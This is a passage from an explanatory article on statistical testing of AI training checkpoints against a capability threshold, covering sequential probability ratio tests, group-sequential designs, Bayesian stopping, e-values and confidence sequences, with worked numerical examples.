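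The developer can plan for a restart by reserving part of the error budget, as in online fallback. For example, it could assign 2.5% to checkpoint 1 and 2.5% to checkpoint 11. At the 2.5% level, it clears a checkpoint that solves 49 or fewer tasks, a result that occurs 1.7% of the time when the true rate is 60%. If the first sequence fails, the developer can start again at checkpoint 11 with the reserved 2.5%. If the first ten checkpoints all pass, their 2.5% carries over, and the developer can test checkpoint 11 at the full 5%. The total chance of a false clearance remains at most 5%, but under the stricter cutoff a checkpoint with a true rate of 50% clears only 46% of the time. Fixed-sequence testing is fallback with the whole 5% assigned to checkpoint 1.

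Medical regulators face a related problem when a manufacturer keeps updating diagnostic software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving such updates automatically. Under one simple rule, the regulator approves an update if a test at a fixed level shows it is acceptable compared with the current version. An acceptable update can be slightly worse on some measures, and some bad updates pass by chance. In simulations of rules without an error guarantee, performance regularly deteriorated over successive approvals, which is called *bio-creep*. Two rules that limited the error over the whole sequence controlled bio-creep and still let through most of the beneficial updates.

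The same thing could happen to a developer that clears each checkpoint by showing that it is not much more capable than the last cleared checkpoint. If the developer tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points each time, five clearances can take the true rate from 50% to 60% even if every test result is correct. The developer can avoid this by comparing every checkpoint with the fixed threshold.

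### A small screening test and a larger confirmation

The developer can screen all the checkpoints with a small test and give a larger one only to those that score fairly high. This saves testing if most of them are well below the threshold. The EU Code's approach is similar, with lighter evaluations during training followed by a full assessment before release.

In the running example, the developer could screen each checkpoint with 100 tasks. If a checkpoint solves at least 55, the developer tests it on 500 new tasks and treats the threshold as crossed if it solves at least 276. A 50% checkpoint passes the screen 18.4% of the time and solves 276 of the 500 tasks 1.13% of the time. Because the second set of tasks is new, the developer can multiply these chances:

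0.184 × 0.0113 = 0.21%

This is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.25% per checkpoint, so the chance of any false crossing among 20 checkpoints is less than 5%. A confirmation trigger of 275 would be slightly too low.

If all 20 checkpoints are at 50%, the screen takes 2,000 task attempts. On average 3.7 checkpoints go on to the second test, which adds about 1,840 attempts, for a total of about 3,800. Testing all 20 checkpoints once at the same level, with a 5% chance of missing a 60% checkpoint, would take 496 tasks each, or about 9,900 attempts.

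The two-stage design misses more crossings, however. The screen misses a 60% checkpoint 13% of the time, and the confirmation misses about 1% of those that pass, for a total of 14%. A larger second test would barely help, because checkpoints that fail the screen never reach it, so the developer has to lower the screening score. If the developer retests every checkpoint that solves at least 52 tasks, using 600 new tasks and a trigger of 331, the total chance of a miss falls to 4.9%, and the chance of any false crossing among 20 checkpoints stays just below 5%. This version takes about 6,600 attempts on average when all the checkpoints are at 50%. At an equal miss rate, two stages therefore save about a third of the attempts, rather than the 60% in the first comparison.

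The savings are also smaller when the model is close to the threshold, because more checkpoints need confirmation. If the last six of the 20 checkpoints are at 60%, the original design takes about 5,900 attempts instead of 3,800. But once the developer has confirmed a crossing and added safeguards, it may not need to confirm later ones.

The original design involves many more attempts than tasks. The developer needs only 600 different tasks, because it can use the same 100 for every screen and the same 500 for every confirmation. The calculation requires the screening and confirmation sets to be separate, but each set can be reused across checkpoints because the union bound allows their errors to be related.

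Splitting an existing test in half is much less effective than adding tasks for the checkpoints that need them. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a test comparing two groups of 500 records has 99% power. If an analyst splits the records in half and requires a significant result in both halves, the power of each test falls to 87%, and the chance that both detect the difference is only about 76%. The chance of a false positive also falls, from 5% to 0.25%, but over 25 independent hypotheses the chance of at least one is about 6%. The screening design loses less power because its first test is deliberately lenient, and its second is large enough to reject most of the checkpoints that pass the first by luck.

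## How does a sequential probability ratio test decide on one checkpoint?

A developer that watches test results arrive one task at a time often thinks it knows the answer before the last one. Stopping early would save testing, but a developer that stops when the result looks right, and otherwise continues, has many opportunities to get that result by chance. This practice is called *optional stopping*.

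In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated testing affects the chance of a false positive. They considered a researcher who tests the data at a nominal 5% level and, if the result isn't significant, collects more data and tests all of it again. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter on these methods, the chance of a false positive is 14.2% after five equally spaced tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Five independent tests would give 23%, which is higher than 14.2% because each repeated test includes all the earlier data.

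The effect is smaller for pass/fail results. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated part of the 1969 calculation with 10,000 simulated series. About 23% of them gave a false positive when tested after every observation up to the 100th. Counts are whole numbers, so the actual false positive rate of each test is usually below the nominal 5%, and no result can be significant before the sixth observation.

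Using a stricter significance level at each look offsets the increase in error from repeated testing. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%.

A developer may use optional stopping without noticing, for example by rerunning a test whenever the score is close. Suppose the developer clears a checkpoint if it solves at most 51 of 100 tasks. If it solves 52 to 59, the developer runs 100 new tasks and clears it if it solves at most 108 of all 200. For a dangerous checkpoint with a true success rate of 60%, each cutoff alone would give a false clearance less than 5% of the time. Together they do so 7.2% of the time, because a checkpoint that narrowly fails gets a second chance to pass. The chance is also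 7.2% if the developer instead discards each close score and reruns the test on 100 new tasks until a score falls outside the 52 to 59 range.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for stopping a test early while still controlling the risk of error. The US authorities kept his 1943 report restricted because the method saved so much testing. Wald (1945) published the rule as the *sequential probability ratio test* in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. His less technical paper of the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, explains that the investigator chooses two values of the quantity being measured and the acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each.

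In the running example, the two values are true success rates of 50% and 60%, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of error at each. After every task, it calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 60% than at 50%. This is the *likelihood ratio*. A solved task multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a failed task multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, so the developer keeps a running total:

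total = 0.182 × tasks solved − 0.223 × tasks failed

Let α be the permitted chance of a false crossing and β the permitted chance of a missed crossing. The developer continues until the total reaches one of two boundaries:

- At ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 or above, it stops and treats the threshold as crossed.
- At ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 or below, it stops and clears the checkpoint.

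A checkpoint that solves 60 of the first 100 tasks has a total of 60 × 0.182 − 40 × 0.223, or about 2.0. The fixed test would have declared a crossing, but Wald's test continues. For Wald's test to stop at 100 tasks, the checkpoint would need at least 63 successes for a crossing or at most 47 for a clearance. The developer stops when the number solved is at least about 7.3 above or below 55% of the number attempted. The shortest possible test takes 14 failures in a row for a clearance, or 17 successes in a row for a crossing.

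The boundaries control the errors however long the test lasts. A total of 2.94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, so every series of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable at 60% as at 50%. Adding up all such series gives

P(crossing declared at 50%) ≤ P(crossing declared at 60%)/19

The probability on the right can't exceed 1, so the chance of a false crossing is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. If the test declares a crossing 95% of the time when the true rate is 60%, the bound is exactly 5%. The same argument with the two rates swapped limits the chance of a missed crossing.

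### How many tasks does it take?

The average length follows from the average change per task. At a true rate of 60%, the total rises by

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201

on average with each task. The test ends near 2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final total is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Wald showed that the average number of tasks multiplied by the average change per task equals the average final total. The average length is therefore 2.65/0.0201, or about 132 tasks. At 50%, the total falls by 0.0204 per task, which gives about 130.

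A fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 265 tasks, so Wald's test halves the number of tasks on average. The number varies a lot from test to test, and about one in ten needs more tasks than the fixed test.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether changes to an AI agent have made it worse, reports similar savings for distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. A fixed test needs 109 trials, while the paper puts the sequential test's average at 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. These figures were calculated, not measured, and the 34 looks too low. With permitted error rates of 5% and 10%, Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 trials if the agent is fine and 53 if it has got worse, which is still a saving of about half.

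Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The theorem requires each hypothesis to specify a single rate for the checkpoint, and it covers only the average number of observations at those two rates.

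The boundaries are also slightly inexact, because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) traces the gap between the intended and actual error rates to this overshoot. In the running example, the total overshoots by at most 0.223. The actual error rates are a little below 5%, and the test takes a few more tasks on average than the formula gives.

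A more serious problem arises if the attempts aren't independent. The test needs a fresh random task for each attempt, and 130 tasks is already more than the developer's set contains. Suppose the developer draws repeatedly at random from the same 100 tasks, of which 55 are easy for the checkpoint and 45 are hard, as in the earlier example. A checkpoint with a true rate of 50% then succeeds on 53% of attempts, and the chance of a false crossing rises from 5% to 23%. The developer may also stop before reaching the hard tasks if the set starts with the easiest ones.

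Early stopping also distorts the score. If the test declares a crossing after 50 tasks, the checkpoint must have succeeded on at least 35 of them, so its score is at least 70% even if its true success rate is 60%. A developer that plots these scores during training will see larger swings than really occurred.

### Between the two hypotheses

A real checkpoint's true rate can differ from both 50% and 60%. It might be 45% or 57%, for example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of testing for automated driving, notes that Wald's test also works for hypotheses of the form "at most" and "at least". In the running example, the false-crossing rate for true rates of 50% or below is highest at 50%, and the missed-crossing rate for true rates of 60% or above is highest at 60%. The test gives no guarantee for true rates between 50% and 60%.

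| True success rate | Chance that the test declares a crossing | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.1% | 48 |
| 45% | 0.3% | 72 |
| 50% | 5% | 130 |
| 52% | 15% | 170 |
| 55% | 50% | 213 |
| 58% | 85% | 172 |
| 60% | 95% | 132 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 49 |

The test finishes fastest when a checkpoint's success rate is clearly low or clearly high, which suits a training run that begins with weak checkpoints. It is slowest at a success rate of about 55%, where successes and failures cancel out and the total is about equally likely to reach either boundary first. That is acceptable if the developer doesn't mind adding safeguards at 55%, and the developer should choose the lower rate so that this is true.

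The choice of alternative hypothesis largely determines how much testing is needed, yet the driving study describes one common way of deriving it as arbitrary. If the developer wanted to separate 55% from 60%, with the same 5% error rates, the average test length would rise from about 130 tasks to about 520.

A test can go on for a very long time when the true rate is near 55%, so the developer needs to set a maximum length. With a limit of 400 tasks, about one test in seven would still be undecided at a true rate of 55%, and about one in fifty at 50% or 60%. The developer must decide in advance how to classify an undecided checkpoint. If it counts as crossed, the limit can't increase the chance of a false clearance, because it only removes opportunities to clear, but the chance of a false crossing at 50% rises by about 2 percentage points. If it counts as cleared, the limit raises the chance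 of a false clearance and can't increase the chance of a false crossing.

### A few planned looks

Checking after every task is awkward when a developer runs hundreds of tasks in parallel. *Group-sequential* designs, which are common in medical trials, allow a small number of planned looks at the accumulated data. *Sequential Analysis* compares several ways of setting the critical value for each look. Pocock's design uses the same value at every look. For three looks and a two-sided error rate of 5%, the result has to be at least 2.29 standard errors from the null value, instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict at first and relaxes later, with critical values of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00.

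Suppose the developer checks the results after 100, 200 and 300 tasks and wants no more than about a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the threshold crossed when the true solve rate is 50%. It treats the threshold as crossed as soon as the number of tasks solved reaches the trigger.

| Tasks attempted so far | Pocock trigger | O'Brien–Fleming trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 66 |
| 200 | 115 | 116 |
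| 300 | 168 | 166 |

A checkpoint with a true rate of 60% crosses at the first look 46% of the time under Pocock's design and 13% of the time under O'Brien–Fleming. Testing it takes an average of about 174 tasks under Pocock's design and 213 under O'Brien–Fleming. Pocock's design decides earlier but is slightly more likely to miss the crossing altogether, with a chance of about 6% instead of 4%.

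Neither design saves many tasks on a harmless checkpoint, which seldom reaches a trigger. The developer almost always runs all 300 tasks, while Wald's test would need about 130. Both designs can include a second boundary that stops the test when a crossing has become unlikely, and a developer with many weak checkpoints should add one. If the developer is mainly concerned about a false clearance, that boundary needs its own error rate.

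Both designs fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983 by fixing only how much of the permitted error the researcher may have used by each stage of data collection. The textbook chapter gives the example of a researcher who planned a first look after 66 of 198 observations but made it after 76. The significance level for that look rises from 2.26% to 2.53%, the level for the second falls from 2.17% to 2.04%, and the total error rate stays at 5%. This method divides an error budget between looks at one checkpoint, just as the budget was divided between checkpoints earlier. The researcher may change the schedule for practical reasons but not because of the results, since adding a look because a score was nearly high enough would be optional stopping.

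### Twenty tests still need a joint correction

Wald's boundaries limit the error rate for one checkpoint. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level, each with a true rate of 50%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing is 64%. According to the textbook chapter, a researcher who makes several comparisons and looks at each one several times has to correct for both.

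To correct for testing 20 checkpoints with Wald's test, the developer allows a 0.25% chance of a false crossing at each one, which is the Bonferroni level. This raises the upper boundary to ln(0.95/0.0025) = 5.94 and barely changes the lower boundary. As with fixed tests, the correction works even if the checkpoints share tasks.

| Permitted false crossing / missed crossing | Boundaries | Average tasks at 50% | Average tasks at 55% | Average tasks at 60% | Fixed test |
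|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 2.94 and −2.94 | 130 | 213 | 132 | about 265 |
| 0.25% / 5% | 5.94 and −2.99 | 146 | 437 | 273 | about 496 |
| 5% / 0.25% | 2.99 and −5.94 | 269 | 437 | 148 | about 490 |
| 0.25% / 0.25% | 5.99 and −5.99 | 292 | 882 | 296 | about 775 |

Guarding against false crossings adds few attempts when most checkpoints are harmless. The log-likelihood ratio for a 50% checkpoint usually falls to the lower boundary, which has hardly changed, so the test is only 16 tasks longer on average. Twenty such checkpoints take about 2,900 attempts, compared with about 9,900 for fixed tests with the same error rates and about 6,600 for the two-stage design with the same chance of a miss. Guarding against false clearances takes more attempts, about 5,400, because the ratio has to fall twice as far to clear each harmless checkpoint.

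The last row shows the limits of Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem. With both errors at 0.25%, the sequential test needs fewer than half as many tasks as the fixed test at 50% or 60%, but more than the fixed test at 55%. A developer that expects many checkpoints near 55% should cap the test's length or use a group-sequential design.

Combining Wald's test with fixed-sequence testing avoids much of the extra testing. With boundaries of 5.94 and −2.99, the chance of any false clearance in the series is about 5%. A harmless checkpoint that solves 50% of tasks passes 99.75% of the time, compared with only 62% under fixed tests of 100 tasks. If all 20 checkpoints are like this, they all pass in about 95% of series.

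*AdaStop* (2023), by Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, was an early attempt in machine learning to correct for repeated looks at the data and multiple comparisons at once. It compares reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, whose performance depends heavily on the random start of each training run. Researchers often use very few runs. Of 18 papers from one 2022 conference that used a popular set of simulated-robot tasks, 11 used three to five. AdaStop trains each agent a few times, for example five, compares the scores, and adds runs only where it can't yet tell the agents apart, up to a fixed maximum. In one comparison, it separated two agents on one task after five runs each but still couldn't separate them on another task after 30.

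AdaStop limits the family-wise error rate without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. But for small samples, Mathieu and colleagues prove this limit only for the hypothesis that two agents have the same distribution of scores. Two agents can have the same average score but different spreads, so rejecting that hypothesis doesn't strictly show that one agent is better. AdaStop also compares agents with each other rather than with a fixed threshold.

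### Early stopping in language-model evaluations

Researchers have begun to apply sequential methods to language models, mostly to save money. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's design to recorded results from 206 models that answer questions about images. They started each model with 600 of the benchmark's 14,400 questions, added 100 at a time and stopped when the results met a chosen condition, such as a sufficiently narrow confidence interval or a score clearly above or below a threshold.

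Estimating a score to within 2.5 percentage points took about 20% of the questions. Comparing two models usually took 40% of the benchmark or less if they were more than 2 points apart, but typically took all of it if they were less than 1.2 points apart. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about close models. They add that testing in stages can take more time even when it uses fewer questions.

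Arviv and colleagues also compared their sequential test with a test on a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The fixed test separated 55% of 1,000 pairs of models, and the sequential test separated 76%. The sequential test had an advantage because it could continue to the end of the benchmark when a pair was close. They acknowledge that the fixed test is more efficient per question.

The experiment most similar to a capability threshold test discarded models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. It discarded 86 of the 206 models early and used 30% of the questions. Without the 60-point rule, the same precision required 50% of the questions. The benefit of the rule is uncertain, though, because according to an earlier passage, that precision requires around 30% of the questions with no threshold.

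Arviv and colleagues measure the savings from their procedure but don't report how often it gave a false positive. They also leave out the correction for comparing many models and call this a simplification. The 5% level therefore rests on the theory behind Pocock's design, which assumes independent observations, roughly normal scores and a number of looks fixed in advance. Relying on this theory is reasonable for one model and one threshold, but a developer testing 20 checkpoints would have to add the omitted correction.

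### Does Bayesian stopping control the error?

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a Bayesian method instead. It starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the true rate before the test, and updates them with each result to get a *posterior*. Testing stops when the *credible interval*, the range that contains the true rate with, say, 97% posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. A fallback rule also stops the test if further testing would hardly narrow the interval.

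Pilditch tried this in nine settings, pairing each of three score types (pass/fail, ratings and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten attempts at each. The program completed every run but recorded where it would have stopped, so comparing the early and full results added no new randomness. Early stopping removed between 57% and 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. It removed fewer attempts from pass/fail tests (59% to 84%) than from tests with continuous scores, because each pass/fail attempt provides less information.

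The pass/fail test with a score near 50% can't have reached the target width of 5 percentage points. A 97% interval that narrow requires about 1,900 independent attempts, and the test stopped after about 800 at most, probably because of the fallback rule. A developer that relies on the stated precision should check which rule ended the test.

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task only once in 200 attempts may still be dangerous, but a long run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's program therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

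For a Bayesian, early stopping requires no correction because the posterior depends only on the prior and the observed results. It is the same whether the developer planned to stop at that point or stopped on a whim. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued on similar grounds that error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting experimental data. On this view, evidence from 100 tasks is just as strong even if the developer would have continued testing after a different result.

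But a valid posterior doesn't limit how often the developer will clear a dangerous checkpoint. Suppose the developer starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the checkpoint's true rate is 60%, which would make it dangerous, and a 90% chance that it is 50%. It stops testing when it is 95% sure of either rate. Because the prior already favors 50%, the developer clears the checkpoint once the results are 2.1 times as probable at 50% as at 60%. If the true rate is 60%, this happens about 47% of the time. That is consistent with the developer's 95% certainty, because if its prior is right, only 5% of the checkpoints it clears are dangerous. The share is higher if dangerous checkpoints are more common than it assumed. With equal prior chances, the same rule would be Wald's test, stopping at a likelihood ratio of 19 in either direction, and it would clear a dangerous checkpoint 5% of the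 time.

Pilditch's rule doesn't control long-run error either, because it stops according to the width of the interval. In a simulation of the model for pass/fail scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited sample size. If the misses fall equally on both sides, the upper end of the interval lies below the true rate about 10% of the time. A developer that clears a checkpoint when the whole interval is below 60% would then wrongly clear checkpoints more than three times as often as the nominal 3%.

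In another check, Pilditch shuffled the order of the items, and all 90 intervals covered the result. This tests whether order matters, but Pilditch says it doesn't establish long-run coverage. A developer could find the error rate for a threshold decision by simulating the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, on checkpoints with a true rate of 60% and counting how often the procedure clears them. The developer could then adjust the cutoff until the error rate is acceptable, as long as the simulated tasks vary in difficulty as much as the real ones.

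## What do e-values and confidence sequences add?

Wald's test and the group-sequential designs require developers to set a stopping rule before testing begins, but developers may not keep to it. A team may extend a test because the score was close, or return to a checkpoint weeks later with new tasks. An *e-value* is a nonnegative measure of evidence that allows for such changes. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1, so a very large e-value is unlikely.

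### A bet against the null hypothesis

An e-value can be understood as the money held by an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets, before each task, that the checkpoint will solve it. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or unfavorable, so the bettor can't expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at most 50%. Suppose the bettor stakes 20% of the current money on each task at even odds. A solved task then multiplies the money by 1.2, and a failed task multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is p, the expected factor is

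1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p

The expected factor is 1 when p is 50% and less than 1 for every lower rate (0.96 at 40%), so the same bet is valid for every true rate up to 50%. At 55% the expected factor is 1.02, so the bet gives no protection against false crossings by checkpoints with true rates between 50% and 60%. The two factors are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, a closely related method.

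The bettor's money over time is an *e-process*, which means that its expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, as long as the decision to stop depends only on results already seen. Every e-process obeys Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

For a 5% error rate, the money has to reach 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, or after n tasks if that never happens. No bet was favorable, so the expected final amount is at most 1. The bettor who reached 20 still has at least 20, and therefore

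20 × P(the money reaches 20) ≤ expected final amount ≤ 1

The chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Since n can be as large as we like, this bound also holds for a test that never ends.

A developer can therefore stop at any time without raising the error rate above 5%. It can declare a false crossing only if the money reaches 20, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that this ever happens.

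A checkpoint that solves 60 of 100 tasks brings the money to 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5, which is short of 20. The developer can add new tasks and continue from 7.5. If the checkpoint keeps solving 60%, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.0201 per task, as in Wald's test, and the money reaches 20 after about 149 tasks in total. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 checkpoints, the money has to reach 400, which takes about 298 tasks.

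To clear a checkpoint, the developer bets against the cautious null hypothesis that the true rate is at least 60%. A failed task multiplies the money by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and a solved task multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The expected factor is 1 at a true rate of 60% and below 1 at higher rates.

These bets remove a weakness of fixed-sequence testing, which stops as soon as a harmless checkpoint fails its one 100-task test. With an e-process, the developer can keep giving that checkpoint new tasks until the money reaches 20. This is certain to happen eventually, and it takes about 147 tasks if the checkpoint's score stays at 50%. The chance of any false clearance in the sequence is still at most 5%.

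### How large should the bets be?

The 20% stake is the best one if the true rate is 60%. More generally, the money grows fastest if the bettor stakes a share 2p − 1 of it on each task, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. The logarithm of the money then grows on average by

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

per task. The developer doesn't know p, and a poor guess can be expensive. The table gives the number of tasks needed to reach 20 if the checkpoint solves tasks at a steady rate.

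| Share of money staked on each task | Tasks needed at 55% | Tasks needed at 60% | Tasks needed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 598 | 199 | 85 |
| 20% | never | 149 | 49 |
| 40% | never | never | 36 |
| A third of the starting money on each of these | 815 | 187 | 45 |

Stakes that are too large lose money in the long run even when the odds favor the bettor, because each loss removes more than a win of the same size can restore. The method in the last row avoids this by dividing the starting money between three bettors and adding up what they have. It is never the fastest choice but works at all three rates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) divides the money between five stakes from 3% to 50%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) averages over every multiple of a base bet from 0 to 1. It proves that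 after n bets the result is at most about 2.7(n + 1) times smaller than the best multiple would have given. After 300 bets that is a factor of about 800, so the guarantee is weak in a short test.

The bettor can also learn from the results, for example by estimating the true rate before each task and adjusting the stake. The only requirement is to fix each stake before seeing the next result. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) uses this approach to decide when a language model has generated enough answers to a question, with stakes based on a second model's ratings of the answers. Poor ratings delay a conclusion but do not raise the chance of a false one above the chosen level.

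### Combining evidence from many checkpoints

Suppose the developer wants to know whether any of its 20 checkpoints has crossed the 50% threshold. The average of their e-values is also an e-value, because expected values add up no matter how the tests depend on one another. The developer can therefore reject the claim that all 20 checkpoints are at or below 50% if the average reaches 20.

The average e-value is valid but not very powerful. If 14 checkpoints each solve 50 of 100 tasks and six solve 60, the e-values are about 0.13 for each of the 14 and 7.5 for each of the six, and the average across all 20 is only 2.3.

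Multiplying e-values can provide much stronger evidence. Two checkpoints that each solve 60 tasks give 7.5 × 7.5, or about 56, well above 20. But a bettor who starts at the first checkpoint and carries the money forward would lose almost all of it on the first 14 checkpoints. The developer therefore has to decide when to start betting before seeing the scores. Methods for detecting change, which the next section covers, start new bets along the way.

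A product is an e-value only if each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. New tasks for each checkpoint satisfy this condition, but reused tasks can break it. In the earlier example, a 50% checkpoint solves an easy task 80% of the time and a hard task 20% of the time. The expected factor is 1.12 on an easy task and 0.88 on a hard one, and since half the tasks in the population are easy, the average is 1. If two such checkpoints attempt the same task, the expected product is

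(1.12² + 0.88²)/2 = 1.0144

Over 100 tasks this grows to 1.0144^100, or about 4.2, even though both checkpoints are at 50%. With three checkpoints it is about 69. The second and third bettors profit from the same lucky draw of tasks as the first. This problem arises because the threshold concerns a wider population of tasks. If the developer only wanted to know the checkpoint's success rate on these 100 tasks, it could multiply the results of complete reruns, as long as the model's responses were independent.

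Earlier results on the same tasks can also invalidate the bets on a single checkpoint, because they show which tasks are easy. A bettor who stakes money only on 50 easy tasks has an expected total of 1.12^50, or about 289. A developer that reuses tasks must therefore set the stakes without looking at how earlier checkpoints did on those tasks.

A high average or product of the e-values shows that some checkpoint has probably crossed the threshold, but not which one. To identify it, the developer can apply a Bonferroni correction to the e-values and count a checkpoint as having crossed only if its own e-value reaches 20 × 20 = 400. This correction is valid even if the checkpoints share tasks. In a 100-task test, a checkpoint must solve 70 tasks to reach 400, compared with 65 under the ordinary Bonferroni correction.

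*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict correction called direct e-Holm. The required e-value starts at 20 and rises by 20 − e for every checkpoint whose e-value e is below 20. Suppose 14 checkpoints have e-values of 0.13, five have 7.5 and one has a much higher value. The highest then has to reach about 361 instead of 400. Moderate evidence from other checkpoints therefore lowers the requirement slightly, but with 100 tasks the highest-scoring checkpoint still has to solve 70.

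If the number of checkpoints is unknown, the developer can divide the 5% permitted error unequally among them. Singh and Ray Chowdhury, who don't know how many different answers a model will produce, give the j-th answer a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) of the permitted error. These shares add up to 1. For checkpoints, this rule would require an e-value of 20 × j × (j + 1), which is 40 for the first checkpoint and 4,800 for the fifteenth. A checkpoint at a steady 60% reaches 4,800 after about 421 tasks, compared with 298 tasks when the series is known to have 20 checkpoints. Under the comparable schedule for fixed 100-task tests, a checkpoint that fell short couldn't make up for it by running more tasks.

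A developer that only needs to limit the false discovery rate can use *e-BH*, a version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for e-values. It finds the largest number k such that at least k checkpoints have an e-value of 400/k or more, and treats the k checkpoints with the highest e-values as having crossed the threshold. A single checkpoint needs an e-value of 400, two need 200 each, and six need about 67 each, which corresponds to 66 solved tasks out of 100.

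The proof doesn't require independent tests. If e-BH selects k checkpoints, each false crossing adds 1/k to the share of false results. Each selected checkpoint has an e-value, e, of at least 400/k, so 1/k is at most e/400. At most 20 checkpoints can be false crossings, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false results is at most 20/400, or 5%. Like the original procedure, e-BH is better suited to choosing checkpoints for closer examination than to clearing them.

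### Confidence sequences

An e-value tests one claim, but a developer often wants a range of plausible success rates. It can get one by running a separate bet against every possible true rate. After each task, the developer keeps the rates against which the money has always stayed below 1/α, a method described in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026). These ranges form a *confidence sequence*. A 95% sequence excludes the true rate only if the money from the bet against it reaches 20. The chance of that is at most 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at a sample size chosen in advance.

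In the running example, the developer could apply these rules after every task:

- **Crossed:** the whole range is above 50%.
- **Below:** the whole range is below 60%.
- **Continue:** neither is true yet.

A range such as 52% to 58% meets both conditions, so the developer should decide in advance which rule takes priority. Such a range indicates that the checkpoint is below the threshold but closer to it than the running example assumes. The ranges also remain valid if the developer later moves the threshold, because they estimate the success rate, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

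A confidence sequence is wider than a confidence interval for a fixed sample size. The table assumes that the checkpoint has solved exactly 60% of its tasks and that the bettor spreads the starting money evenly over all possible true rates.

| Tasks | Fixed-size 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 44% to 75% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 52% to 68% |
| 1,600 | 58% to 62% | 56% to 64% |

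The confidence sequence is about 60% wider at 100 tasks. It excludes 50% after about 279 tasks, while the bettor who guessed the right stake reached 20 after 149. It needs more tasks because it bounds the true rate on both sides and doesn't require a guess about that rate.

The range also has to allow for the choice of tasks. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on a sample from a fixed pool of questions, divides the permitted error in two. One part covers the model's average on the whole pool, and the other covers the difference between the pool and the wider population. The second part widens the range on each side by

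√(ln(2/α₂)/(2N))

where N is the number of questions in the pool and α₂ is the error assigned to this part. With N = 100 and α₂ = 2.5%, the range becomes about 15 percentage points wider on each side, and no number of reruns can reduce this. Keeping the addition below 2 points would take about 5,500 tasks. The formula allows for the worst case, so a developer that knows more about its tasks could use a smaller addition, but a range from repeated runs of 100 tasks still can't settle whether a checkpoint is at 50% or 60% in the wider population.

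Reporting separate ranges for several kinds of task requires more testing. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one pooled confidence sequence with the average of separate sequences for J equally important groups. The averaged range is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, so with four groups it would be at least twice as wide. A developer that needs only the overall rate should therefore pool the results.

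### Studies of language models

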